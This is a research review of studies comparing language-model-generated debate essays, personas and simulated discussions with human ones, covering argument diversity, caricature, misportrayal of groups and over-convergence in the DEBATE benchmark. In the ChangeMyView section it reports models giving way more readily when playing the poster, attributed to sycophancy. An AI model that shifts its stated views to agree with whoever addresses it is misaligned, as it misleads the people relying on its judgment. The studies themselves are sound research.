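To learn whether generated speakers use the same arguments as people, a researcher has to put the same question to both and compare what they write. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, did this with two collections of public debate. The first was Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, which posed a question and published essays by several invited writers. They used 195 of its debates, with 1,039 essays of about 350 words each. The second was a set of 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review, in which commissioned writers reply to a lead essay, with 448 replies of around 1,150 words each. They left out questions whose answers change from year to year.

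Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote essays on the same questions. The basic prompt included the question, a length, the date of the original debate and an instruction not to use hindsight. Essays can show which arguments people give, but not how they answer one another.

### Matching the arguments

A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to one main argument and a list of supporting ones. It then compared every pair of main arguments within a debate and labelled the pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs, and the model's labels agreed with each of theirs 93% of the time on whether a pair matched.

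An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues compared groups at the same sample size m, which was at most five for main arguments. Suppose a group has n arguments and argument i matches dᵢ of the others. The chance that a random sample of m arguments containing i has no match for it is

C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

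where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unique rate is the average of this chance over the whole group. If two of nine writers make the same argument and the sample size is five, the chance for each is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, so each counts as half unique.

In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. The gap also appeared in the six most recent forums, all published after the training cutoff of at least one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

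Each model wrote several essays on a question, and the researchers kept one representative argument per model, so the 3.4% measures how far the typical answers of five models coincide and leaves out any unusual ones. Editors had picked the human writers, presumably because they would disagree. Both choices widen the gap between models and people, though they seem unlikely to account for all of it. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a debate livelier by giving each speaker a different company's model.

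### Plausible arguments, narrow range

With the basic prompt, 77% of the models' main arguments in the newspaper debates matched at least one that a human writer had made. The models mostly produced one position that people do take and left out the others.

Nine people wrote essays for a newspaper debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows some of the main arguments and how many writers or models made each.

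| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, basic prompt (of 5) | Models, prompt for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep essential hygiene, but give up the pursuit of total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, which saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Nineteenth-century society and advertising created the obsession | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards of cleanliness differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
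| Rigid control is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purification rituals are a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sterility cuts people off from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five basic essays make the moderation argument, which only two of the nine writers (22%) made. Checking the essays for realism would not reveal this difference, because people did make that argument. A researcher who used the essays to report what commentators say would omit advertising, religion and hand washing, and would make the commentators appear to agree.

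A single generated answer may cover more ground than a human one, so reading the answers one at a time does not reveal how similar the generated ones are. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The median generated answer raised four themes, compared with one for the median human answer. But the generated answers were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the human answers, where 1 would mean identical. Requests for data to be deleted also appeared almost three times as often in the human answers as in the generated ones.

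### Firmness and supporting reasons

On the 97 newspaper questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of model-generated essays from the basic prompt. The size of this gap is uncertain because a model labeled the essays, and the only check on its labels was one researcher's reading of 20 essays, which agreed with them 70% of the time. The direction of the gap fits Lyman and colleagues' finding that post-trained models express less dislike than a prompt calls for.

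Models also give a narrower range of reasons for the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues picked out 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models shared a main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to cite specifics, such as the failures of flood protection during Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes physically separated from cars, while models relied on general principles and unnamed "research".

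A smaller analysis of 26 debates may matter more for dialogues with set positions. The researchers compared essays strongly in favour of a proposition with essays strongly against it, using generated essays from a prompt that asked for variety. Between opposing human essays, 6.5% of supporting arguments overlapped, compared with 12.7% between opposing generated essays. For example, on whether Western child labour standards should apply in developing countries, generated essays on both sides included the warning that bans push children into more dangerous informal work. The supporter concluded that bans need to come with money for schools and families, while the opponent concluded that bans backfire. A dialogue that draws on such essays could make the two sides look closer than they are, although real opponents do share premises.

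The generated essays were also more purely argumentative, while people mixed in more explanation and some storytelling. In the newspaper debates, 71.5% of the paragraphs people wrote were mainly argument, compared with about 89% for models, even when prompts asked for variety or described a particular writer.

### Asking for variety

The prompt for variety was an instruction to write as many essays as the debate had human writers, all at once, with positions and reasons as different as possible. This largely worked. The share of unique main arguments within one model's set ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini, well above the human rate. A typical model's set covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models' sets covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made and 67.8% of those that only one person made.

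Kim and colleagues do not say how many of the arguments a second panel of people would have found, which would help show whether half is a poor result, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When they counted all the writers in each debate, 61.9% of human main arguments matched nothing that the other writers said, so the others had covered only about 38%. The comparison is loose because it counts every argument rather than every distinct one, and because editors may have avoided inviting two people to say the same thing. Still, it suggests that a model with this prompt may cover a debate about as well as another handful of invited writers would.

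With the added variety, the models produced more arguments that none of the human writers had made. Depending on the model, only 47.6% to 60.3% of the main arguments now matched a human one. With about five writers per debate, some of the rest are surely arguments that other people make. For example, three of the five models generated the argument that restaurants should take salt shakers off the table to reduce sodium consumption. None of the six human writers made that argument, but the idea is a familiar one. Other cases look more like a shared tendency of the models. On Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five produced the argument that the movement of technology workers into government was a necessary corrective, which no human writer had argued. None of the five produced one writer's objection that the industry's lobbying for more H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers,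 harms American workers.

Prompting for variety is a reasonable way to list what people might say about euthanasia, but it can't show how common each argument is, because the prompt instructs the model to spread its answers out. The prompt also didn't make the essays much firmer. They divided between the two sides almost exactly as the human essays did, but only 66.4% took a strong stance.

Researchers also try to get variety by adding detail to personas or letting agents talk to each other, and often do both at once. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, separated the two. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions that real chatbot users had asked, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. The models were given either no persona or one with one of four levels of detail, from a one-sentence occupation to a life story. The model gave a single answer, went through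 a three-round interview, or joined a three-round discussion among five agents. Another model then extracted the separate opinions from each text. The main measure was the average distance in meaning between pairs of opinions.

A one-sentence persona such as "You are an elementary school teacher" gave most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably help, and on three models it reduced variety. Further adding education, income, religion and politics made almost no difference, and a life story of about 150 words gave a modest gain. Using more personas brought in more new opinions than writing longer descriptions. When Yao split 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the categories of opinion in one group were missing from another. Some of that difference is noise, since about 30% of the categories in one random half of a model's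 output are missing from the other half.

Interviews and group discussions brought out largely different opinions, so Yao recommends running both and merging the results. But the discussions removed much of the variety that personas had added. Compared with no persona, the most detailed personas raised the number of opinion categories by 82% in interviews, 46% in single answers and only 15% in discussions. Telling the agents to look for disagreement did not make their opinions more varied.

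A general instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect in Yao's experiment, which seems to contradict the success of the prompt for variety. The results probably differ because Yao's models wrote each answer in a separate call, without access to the others, whereas a model that writes five essays in one go can avoid repeating itself. Yao had no human answers for comparison, so the experiment shows how to get more variety from a model but not whether that variety matches the variety found among people. Yao also concedes that the measures could reward irrelevant or implausible opinions.

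Automatic quality checks may reduce variety further. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators of the kind developers and researchers use to score text. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, whether people or models had written them, although for one evaluator the preference among human essays was not statistically significant. When a human essay and a generated essay made the same main argument, two evaluators trained on human preferences favoured the generated essay in every debate. Developers use evaluators like these in post-training, which may be one cause of the narrow range of generated arguments. A researcher who uses one to select the best dialogues risks discarding the unusual opponents.

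### Personas and caricature

Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography. This description fixed the position the models argued for but did not supply the writer's particular reasons for holding it. When one model wrote as different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% for human writers. When five models wrote as the same person, the rate was 6.8%.

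A persona can also take over the answer. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, an early attempt to measure this, defined a caricature by two properties. The text has to be recognisable as the persona's (individuation), and it has to play up the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). To test individuation, they trained a classifier to tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". For exaggeration, they found the words that separate a persona speaking on no particular topic from a "person" speaking on the topic, and used them to define a direction in a space of meanings. If s is a text's average similarity to that direction, then

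exaggeration = [s(persona on topic) − s("person" on topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s("person" on topic)]

A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as an unspecified person would, and a score of 1 means it talks as if it had no topic. For example, GPT-4's non-binary persona wrote about identity when given the topic of computers and electronics.

In simulated forum posts, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific or disputed ones, so caricature may be somewhat less of a problem in debates on a stated proposition. But the method compares generated texts only with each other, so it cannot measure how far a persona departs from real people. It can also miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, although one of its posts with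 no set topic praised a new vacuum cleaner.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) compared replies by 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 American election with replies that models wrote to the same posts while imitating those users. When the prompt stated only the user's political leaning, about 45% of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were recognisably Republican. Adding the user's profile and past posts raised the share to 95%. For politically neutral users, the same change cut the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. The extra detail also led models to use more toxic language and more partisan hashtags than the users did in their own replies, and models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

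Generated essays were too mild and these replies were too partisan, but both results can be right. A post-trained model writes cautiously when it has only a question to go on, but when it is given a page of someone's political posts, it exaggerates their partisanship. So no single correction, such as asking every speaker to be more forceful, will make generated opponents as firm as real ones.

### Speaking for a group

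A model asked to answer as a member of a social group may reproduce the members' own views or outsiders' ideas of them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also had four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answer from the perspective of each identity, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations.

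One question asked what it is like to have the identity in America today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The generated answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The effect was weaker on political questions but remained for several groups, including non-binary people (32 of 48 comparisons) and women (26 of 48). When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

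Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and attribute it to the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write. A blind woman writing about immigration has little reason to mention that she is blind, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone else writing about blind people. A prompt that uses the phrase may therefore produce an outsider's view. In support of this explanation, Black personas often came closer to what Black participants wrote when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the identity label.

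The study also found that the models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' members did on nearly every measure. Non-binary personas kept describing the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one real respondent explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Raising the randomness of GPT-4's word choice made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) later found uneven flattening in five models, which wrote less varied self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for most others.

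Wang and colleagues give a weak argument for expecting flattening to persist in newer models. They blame the training objective, which they think rewards the most likely text. The objective is to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is how often a continuation occurs in the training text and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. The sum is smallest when q equals p, so if one answer occurs 30% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 30%, not by always producing it. All four models had also been trained further to follow instructions, and base models tend to write more varied text. Different post-training may therefore reduce flattening. Misportrayal will be harder to remove if it comes from who wrote the training text.

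Wang and colleagues' moral objection does not depend on either error. They draw on philosophers who have written about speaking for others, and argue that a group's members have an authority about their own lives that outsiders lack. Replacing them with a simulation, they argue, repeats a long history of ignoring that authority. For example, parents and carers have pressed for medical treatment of autism while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma, and researchers have blindfolded sighted people when they could have asked blind people. Better predictions would not remove this harm, because the group's members would still have no part in the research. Wang and colleagues do not condemn every use. They worry most about questions that only a member can answer, and least about using personas to add ideas to a list. For that purpose, personas built on hobbies and pets worked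 as well as demographic ones.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a reply on accuracy. The study asked models to estimate what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than to speak as a woman. One woman's own judgment is a poor estimate of that percentage because women disagree, and its expected squared error equals the variance of opinion within the group. A model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so the model is the better estimator when that sum is smaller than the variance of opinion. In the study's data, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments.

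This is a good argument for a different use of models. The model does better because the group's members disagree, and the single number it returns contains none of their reasons. Wang and colleagues also found no misportrayal in toxicity ratings, so the two studies hardly conflict. Model estimates may also fail in other settings. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), two small models gave much the same interpretations of open-ended material whichever group they simulated, but predicted highly stereotyped differences between the groups.

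Richer personas are another possible remedy. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) reports that long backstories brought simulated partisans' survey answers closer to those of real partisans. Neither remedy addresses the moral objection. Amin and colleagues accept that people can't be replaced where their participation matters in itself. On this view, a health ministry that consulted simulated disabled people about a euthanasia law would wrong real disabled people even if it predicted their answers correctly.

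## Simulated discussions compared with human discussions

To test how generated speakers respond to an opponent, a researcher needs people to hold the same discussion from the same starting positions. The first studies had no human discussions to compare with and judged their simulations by what social scientists knew about people in general. They still found signs of over-convergence, in which simulated speakers move towards agreement more than people do in the same discussion. Researchers have since studied this fault more than any other.

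### Drift towards the model's own view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, simulated debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration using GPT-3.5 and two smaller models. A model first wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, giving each the typical party view on all four topics. One agent from each party then debated with a third agent, prompted only with "You are an American". After each round, every agent rated the problem's seriousness from 0 to 10, outside the conversation so that the ratings could not influence it.

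The unaffiliated agent's ratings barely moved and showed which way the model leaned when it was not assigned a party. The partisan agents moved towards those ratings. On every topic except illegal immigration, the unaffiliated agent leaned towards the Democratic view, and the Republican agents gave up much of their position. The Republicans drifted the same way when the unaffiliated agent took no part, and even when they debated only other Republicans. People can become more polarised after talking with their own side, as Labour and Conservative supporters did after discussing government policy in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

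To test whether the model's leaning caused the drift, the researchers changed the leaning and kept the agents' prompts the same. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers that a Republican agent had given to 100 political questions. Afterwards, all three agents rated climate change as less of a problem and illegal immigration as more of one. In one version of the model, the unaffiliated agent's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 2.5.

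Models can also drift towards accepted fact. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, used 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a hoax. Ten agents began evenly spread between −2 (strongly against the claim) and +2 (strongly for it). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post and another read it and gave its opinion. When the claims were false, the average opinion fell from 0 to −1.33 and the standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60. In one run, all ten agents began convinced that global warming was a hoax but ended at an average of −1.3. Opinions stayed more varied when the researchers told the agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, with a final standard deviation of 1.24. That resistance came from the prompt, however, and the researchers suggested fine-tuning on real human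 discussions as a better remedy.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found that Republican agents in later models still shifted towards the others. Unlike in earlier models, however, like-minded agents became more extreme on some topics. A persona may also adjust a model's judgment without reversing it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave models 131 personal conflicts from Reddit on which human judges had been evenly split over who was to blame. In three of the four models, every type of persona leaned towards blaming the person who wrote the post, and the persona affected only the strength of that leaning.

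None of these studies had people hold the same discussions. A group of people might also have moved towards the accepted answer on global warming, though probably not as far.

### The DEBATE benchmark

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected the missing human discussions. They recruited 2,832 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and put them in groups of four. They removed groups in which someone dropped out or wrote nothing relevant at some stage, which left 2,788 people in 697 groups.

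Each group discussed one of 107 statements, mostly adapted from international surveys. The researchers chose statements on which Americans' answers varied widely. These include "Euthanasia can be justified" and similar statements about abortion and tariffs, along with less political ones, such as that angels are real. A session lasted 25 to 30 minutes:

1. Each participant privately rated the statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and gave reasons.
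2. In each of three rounds, participants wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with one other member of the group. Everyone met each of the other three once.
3. Each participant privately rated the statement again and gave reasons.

This format lets the researchers know exactly what each person had seen before writing each message. On a forum such as Reddit, nobody can tell which comments a user read before replying.

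Chuang and colleagues then built a digital twin of every participant, a persona based on one real person's answers and intended to predict that person's responses. The twin's prompt included the participant's age, party, religion, occupation and other details, along with their opening rating, the reasons for it and their first public post. In the prompt, the researchers also told the twin that it could change or keep its belief and that it could not look anything up.

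The twins were tested in two ways. In next-message prediction, the twin reads the real conversation up to some point and writes what its participant would say next. The history is always human, so a bad message cannot affect later ones. In full simulation, four twins generate the whole discussion after the opening material. Errors were larger in full simulation, which is also the more relevant test, since a researcher who wants to replace a human discussion will have no human messages to stop errors from carrying forward.

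A model labelled the stance of each public post on the same six-point scale, and its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time. The participants and the twins chose their private ratings on the scale themselves, so those ratings needed no labelling.

### Measuring convergence

To measure whether a group converged, Chuang and colleagues compared the spread of its members' stances at the start and the end:

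ΔSD = standard deviation at the end − standard deviation at the start

Suppose four people begin with ratings of 1, 2, 5 and 6. Their mean is 3.5, and the population standard deviation is √((2.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 2.5²) / 4) = 2.06. If each moves one point towards the middle, the ratings become 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the standard deviation falls to 1.12, so ΔSD is −0.94. ΔSD does not capture movement shared by the whole group. A group that goes from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 4, 5 and 6 has a ΔSD of 0, although every member has moved two points.

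The table shows the average change in full simulation for three small models, before and after fine-tuning on other DEBATE discussions. The "new" topics were not in the fine-tuning data. All three models had already had ordinary post-training, so even before this fine-tuning they were assistants, not base models in the sense used earlier.

| Stance | Topics | Humans | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
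|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Familiar | −0.096 | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.476 → −0.222 |
| Private | New | −0.081 | −0.468 → −0.116 | −0.673 → −0.298 | −0.624 → −0.201 |
| Public | Familiar | −0.085 | −0.179 → −0.106 | −0.326 → −0.145 | −0.348 → −0.118 |
| Public | New | −0.113 | −0.101 → −0.083 | −0.458 → −0.265 | −0.556 → −0.252 |

People converged very little. On familiar topics, the spread of their private ratings fell by 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the untuned Llama twins and 0.06 for the fine-tuned ones. Across the three models and both sets of topics, the untuned twins' private ratings converged roughly four to eight times as much as people's.

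The evidence on public posts is weaker for Llama. On familiar topics, the changes were −0.08 for people, −0.18 for the untuned model and −0.11 for the fine-tuned one. The standard errors were 0.17 for people and 0.14 for the untuned model, so these averages alone can't show that the model converged more than people did. On the new topics, the untuned Llama twins converged about as much as people. Qwen and Mistral converged in public about four to five times as much as people did.

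The published error bars are probably too wide, because Chuang and colleagues combined the standard errors for the start and the end as though they came from unrelated groups. The opening and closing stances belong to the same groups, so a paired comparison would usually be more precise. They did run a paired test on a subset of 39 groups and seven topics, and it supported over-convergence by Llama in both public posts (p = 0.02) and private ratings (p = 0.05). In this subset, the average distance between two members' public stances fell by 0.07 among people and by 0.41 among the twins. People's private ratings fell by 0.36 on average, meaning they became more sceptical of the statements, while the twins' rose by 0.14.

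Much of the excess convergence came from twins moving away from the ends of the scale, where people tended to stay. For example, one participant certainly disagreed that news organisations do a good job of reporting on government leaders, because billionaires own them and profit from division. The participant still thought so after three conversations. The untuned Llama twin started with the same rating and reasons, talked about transparency and fact-checkers, said it had changed its mind and ended at 6 (certain agreement). A simulated discussion can therefore lose a firm opponent by the end, even when the prompt described that opponent accurately.

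Simulated groups also agree too readily when a question has a right answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reran human group discussions with agents that started from the participants' beliefs. The human groups reached full consensus in 24% of cases, and the agent groups did so far more often.

### Whether partners cause the movement

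Why the twins converged is less clear. Chuang and colleagues compared the change in each person's or twin's stance with the gap between their opening stance and their first partner's. People tended to move towards the partner, and untuned twins did so more strongly. The researchers suggest that twins may over-converge because they respond too strongly to their partners. But a twin that drifted towards the middle of the scale regardless of its partner's stance would produce much the same correlation. If a twin starts at 1, the bottom of the scale, any upward drift counts as movement towards its partner unless the partner is also at 1.

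In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated agents change sides because of what other agents say. They ran six recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on Korean policy questions. Each group had six agents, three on each side, who spoke once in each of three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. The researchers then repeated the exercise, but each agent saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as when agents could see one another's turns.

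Most of the movement therefore did not depend on hearing anyone else. The other agents did affect some individual rooms, mainly on a question about whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts. That was also the only question that had closely divided the personas in a survey beforehand. In Chuang's earlier work, older models showed a similar pattern. Agents that gave their opinion repeatedly without ever communicating also drifted towards the accepted fact.

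Agents change their positions much less when their prompt includes the position they started with. In Jang and colleagues' rooms, about half of the agents changed sides when the prompt did not restate their starting position. Adding one line that restated it sharply reduced movement in all six models, as did having the agent argue for the position in an opening turn. Similarly, when the DEBATE researchers removed the opening rating and first post from the memory of twins run on GPT-4o-mini, private spread fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32.

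A researcher can therefore make a simulated opponent of euthanasia firmer with a single sentence, but the resulting firmness says little about real opponents.

A simulated discussion that looks like a good exchange of reasons is not evidence that the reasons changed anyone's position. Jang and colleagues had two other models score the GPT-6 Sol discussions on justification, respect, concern for the common good and whether speakers answered each other. The agents scored well on respect, answered each other more as the rounds went on, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. But on every measure except concern for the common good, discussions in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high as those in which some did.

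Chuang and colleagues also compared the twins with a DeGroot model, a classic numerical model that has no language at all. It moves each person part of the way towards a partner:

new stance = α × own stance + (1 − α) × partner's stance

The researchers chose α, the weight a person gives their own current opinion, by fitting the model to the training discussions. For public posts it was 0.857, so a person at 2 whose partner is at 6 moves to 0.857 × 2 + 0.143 × 6 = 2.57. For private ratings it was 0.924, so people moved even less toward their partners in private.

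Because the formula only averages, it can move partners closer together but never further apart. It produced an average change in public spread of −0.37, a much larger drop than people or the untuned Llama twins showed. Yet in full simulation it did well at predicting each group's change in spread, probably because it makes the same mild adjustment every time, whereas twins sometimes miss badly in both directions. A researcher who only wants to forecast ratings should at least check that a language model beats this formula. However, many researchers also want the arguments, and the formula can't write the discussion.

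### Fine-tuning on human discussions

DEBATE used fine-tuning, as Chuang's earlier work had suggested. Each training example paired what a participant had seen so far with the message they wrote next, and training raised the probability that the model assigned to that message. Llama was trained on 17,057 examples for the test on new groups discussing familiar topics, and the training took eight or nine hours on one graphics processor.

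Fine-tuning corrected much of the excess convergence in private ratings. The fine-tuned Llama twins converged slightly less than people on familiar topics and slightly more on new ones. Their final private ratings were also closer to those of the participants they represented. On familiar topics, the average error fell from 1.81 to 0.98 points on the six-point scale. The twin of the participant who distrusted the news now ended at 1, as the participant had. The untuned twins' explanations of their final opinions had averaged 49 words longer than people's, and fine-tuning cut the difference to 9 words.

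The fine-tuned twins still tended to move towards their partners, at a rate closer to that of people, and their pattern of moves between points on the scale was much more like the human pattern. A lower convergence figure can be misleading on its own, because twins that never changed their opinions would have a ΔSD of 0, which is closer to the human −0.10 than the untuned model's −0.34 is.

The private ratings were still wrong by nearly one point on average, which can easily put a person on the wrong side of a disputed statement. On new topics, the fine-tuned twins' private ratings still converged more than people's, by a factor of about 3.7 for Qwen and 2.5 for Mistral. Mistral's group-by-group error in predicting public convergence on those topics rose from 0.79 to 0.81. Full simulation also remained less accurate than next-message prediction, so the twins still lost accuracy when they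 had to respond to their own earlier text.

The researchers saved up to five versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on validation examples, which came from the same part of the data as the test examples. This probably makes the results look a little better than they would on entirely unseen discussions. But choosing among so few versions is unlikely to explain improvements as large as those in the private ratings.

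### Which arguments change people's minds

A twin might change its mind about as often as its participant but in response to different arguments. In August 2026, Chen, Chen and Li tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". This label therefore comes from the person whose mind changed, whereas most persuasion datasets rely on an outside reader's guess.

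Chen and colleagues selected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, and it had done so without further discussion. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply changed their view. The researchers measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

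Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, meaning the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

The models had similar error rates but made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected a reply that had persuaded the poster in 30.9% of all judgments, and wrongly accepted one that had not in 13.4%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 8.0% and 37.6%. Speakers in a simulated discussion could therefore be too hard or too easy to persuade, depending on the model used.

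The researchers looked for the source of the divergence in three features of the discussions:

- **The wording of the post and reply.** Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Confident language helped with people but made no difference to models.
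- **The kind of claim.** It made no measurable difference to the level of agreement whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy.
- **The means of persuasion.** Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of the models on average. Models gave more weight than people to the writer's expertise or personal experience, at least when the reply combined it with something else.

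The result for emotion is based on only about 60 replies, because few people on this forum argue from emotion alone. If it holds up, it matters for discussions of euthanasia, where a daughter's account of her father's last weeks may move people more than a list of safeguards. A simulated opponent might instead be persuaded by the list and ignore the account.

All eight models were harder to persuade when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini's errors nearly reversed, to 38.2% wrong rejections and 8.6% wrong acceptances. Playing the poster therefore made the models give way more often, possibly because of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever is speaking to it.

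The low kappa has causes besides a failure to reason as people do. The models knew nothing about the posters beyond the post, and another person reading the same text might also guess badly. A missing delta is an uncertain label, because the poster may have changed their mind later in the exchange. Single replies also can't show when people are persuaded in a longer conversation, which researchers have studied by probing models' internal activations.

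Models also differ from people when they do the persuading. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 debates about British government policy on healthcare, immigration and welfare, involving 13 computer science students and nine set-ups built on three models. Crowdworkers who compared short excerpts rated all nine set-ups as more persuasive than every student. The researchers also decided winners by formal rules, under which a speaker could lose by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. By that standard the models did much worse and the students were competitive. This may be partly because models in simulated discussions readily give way, which can lose a debate under these rules. The size of the gap is uncertain because the crowdworkers agreed with each other only weakly and a few students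 arguing one topic are a small sample of human debaters.

### Beyond half an hour of online chat

DEBATE closely matches simulated discussions with human ones, but it covers a narrow kind of human discussion. The participants came from many backgrounds but were not a nationally representative sample. They earned $10 an hour for writing to anonymous strangers assigned by the researchers. People more often discuss euthanasia with relatives or friends they will see again, and they bring up a news story or something a doctor told them.

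Participants were assigned to groups at random rather than choosing whom to talk to, so the study can't test whether like-minded circles become more extreme or how an opinion spreads through a network. Participants gave their final ratings right after the last chat, so we don't know whether any change lasted a week. By dropping incomplete groups, the researchers also excluded people who had left the discussion, and leaving is a common way to respond to an argument.

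Deliberative polls give some idea of how much the setting of a discussion matters. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in moderated groups, and survey them again. One such poll, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared its results with those from 4,088 Americans who discussed policy questions with a language model instead. On the America in One Room questions, the spread of opinion fell by 0.13 in the poll but rose by 0.11 after the conversations with the model. The two settings differ in many ways, but the comparison shows that discussion does not have a fixed effect on the spread of opinion that a simulation could reproduce.

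Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built personas of the America in One Room participants and surveyed them with and without balanced policy briefings. Five questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, measured hostility toward the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. Hostility fell slightly among the real participants, by 0.21 points, but rose by 0.50 among the personas run on GPT-5.1. It fell by 1.04 to 1.42 among those run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, five to seven times the human change, and hardly changed among those run on DeepSeek V3.

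The comparison is uneven because the real participants had also talked to one another and could remember what they thought before, whereas the personas only read the briefing and answered the second survey without any record of their first answers. As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change among people. Relative to this irrelevant reading, the policy briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini. A researcher who compared only the surveys with and without the briefing would therefore have misjudged its effect in both models.

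Jang and colleagues ran a more complete test against a 2017 deliberative poll on the future of two South Korean nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built agents from the survey records of 498 respondents, had the agents deliberate, and compared them with the real panel at several stages. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions later changed. The agents also gave less weight to arguments that the prompt attributed to fellow participants.

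## Generated opinions compared with surveys of populations and groups

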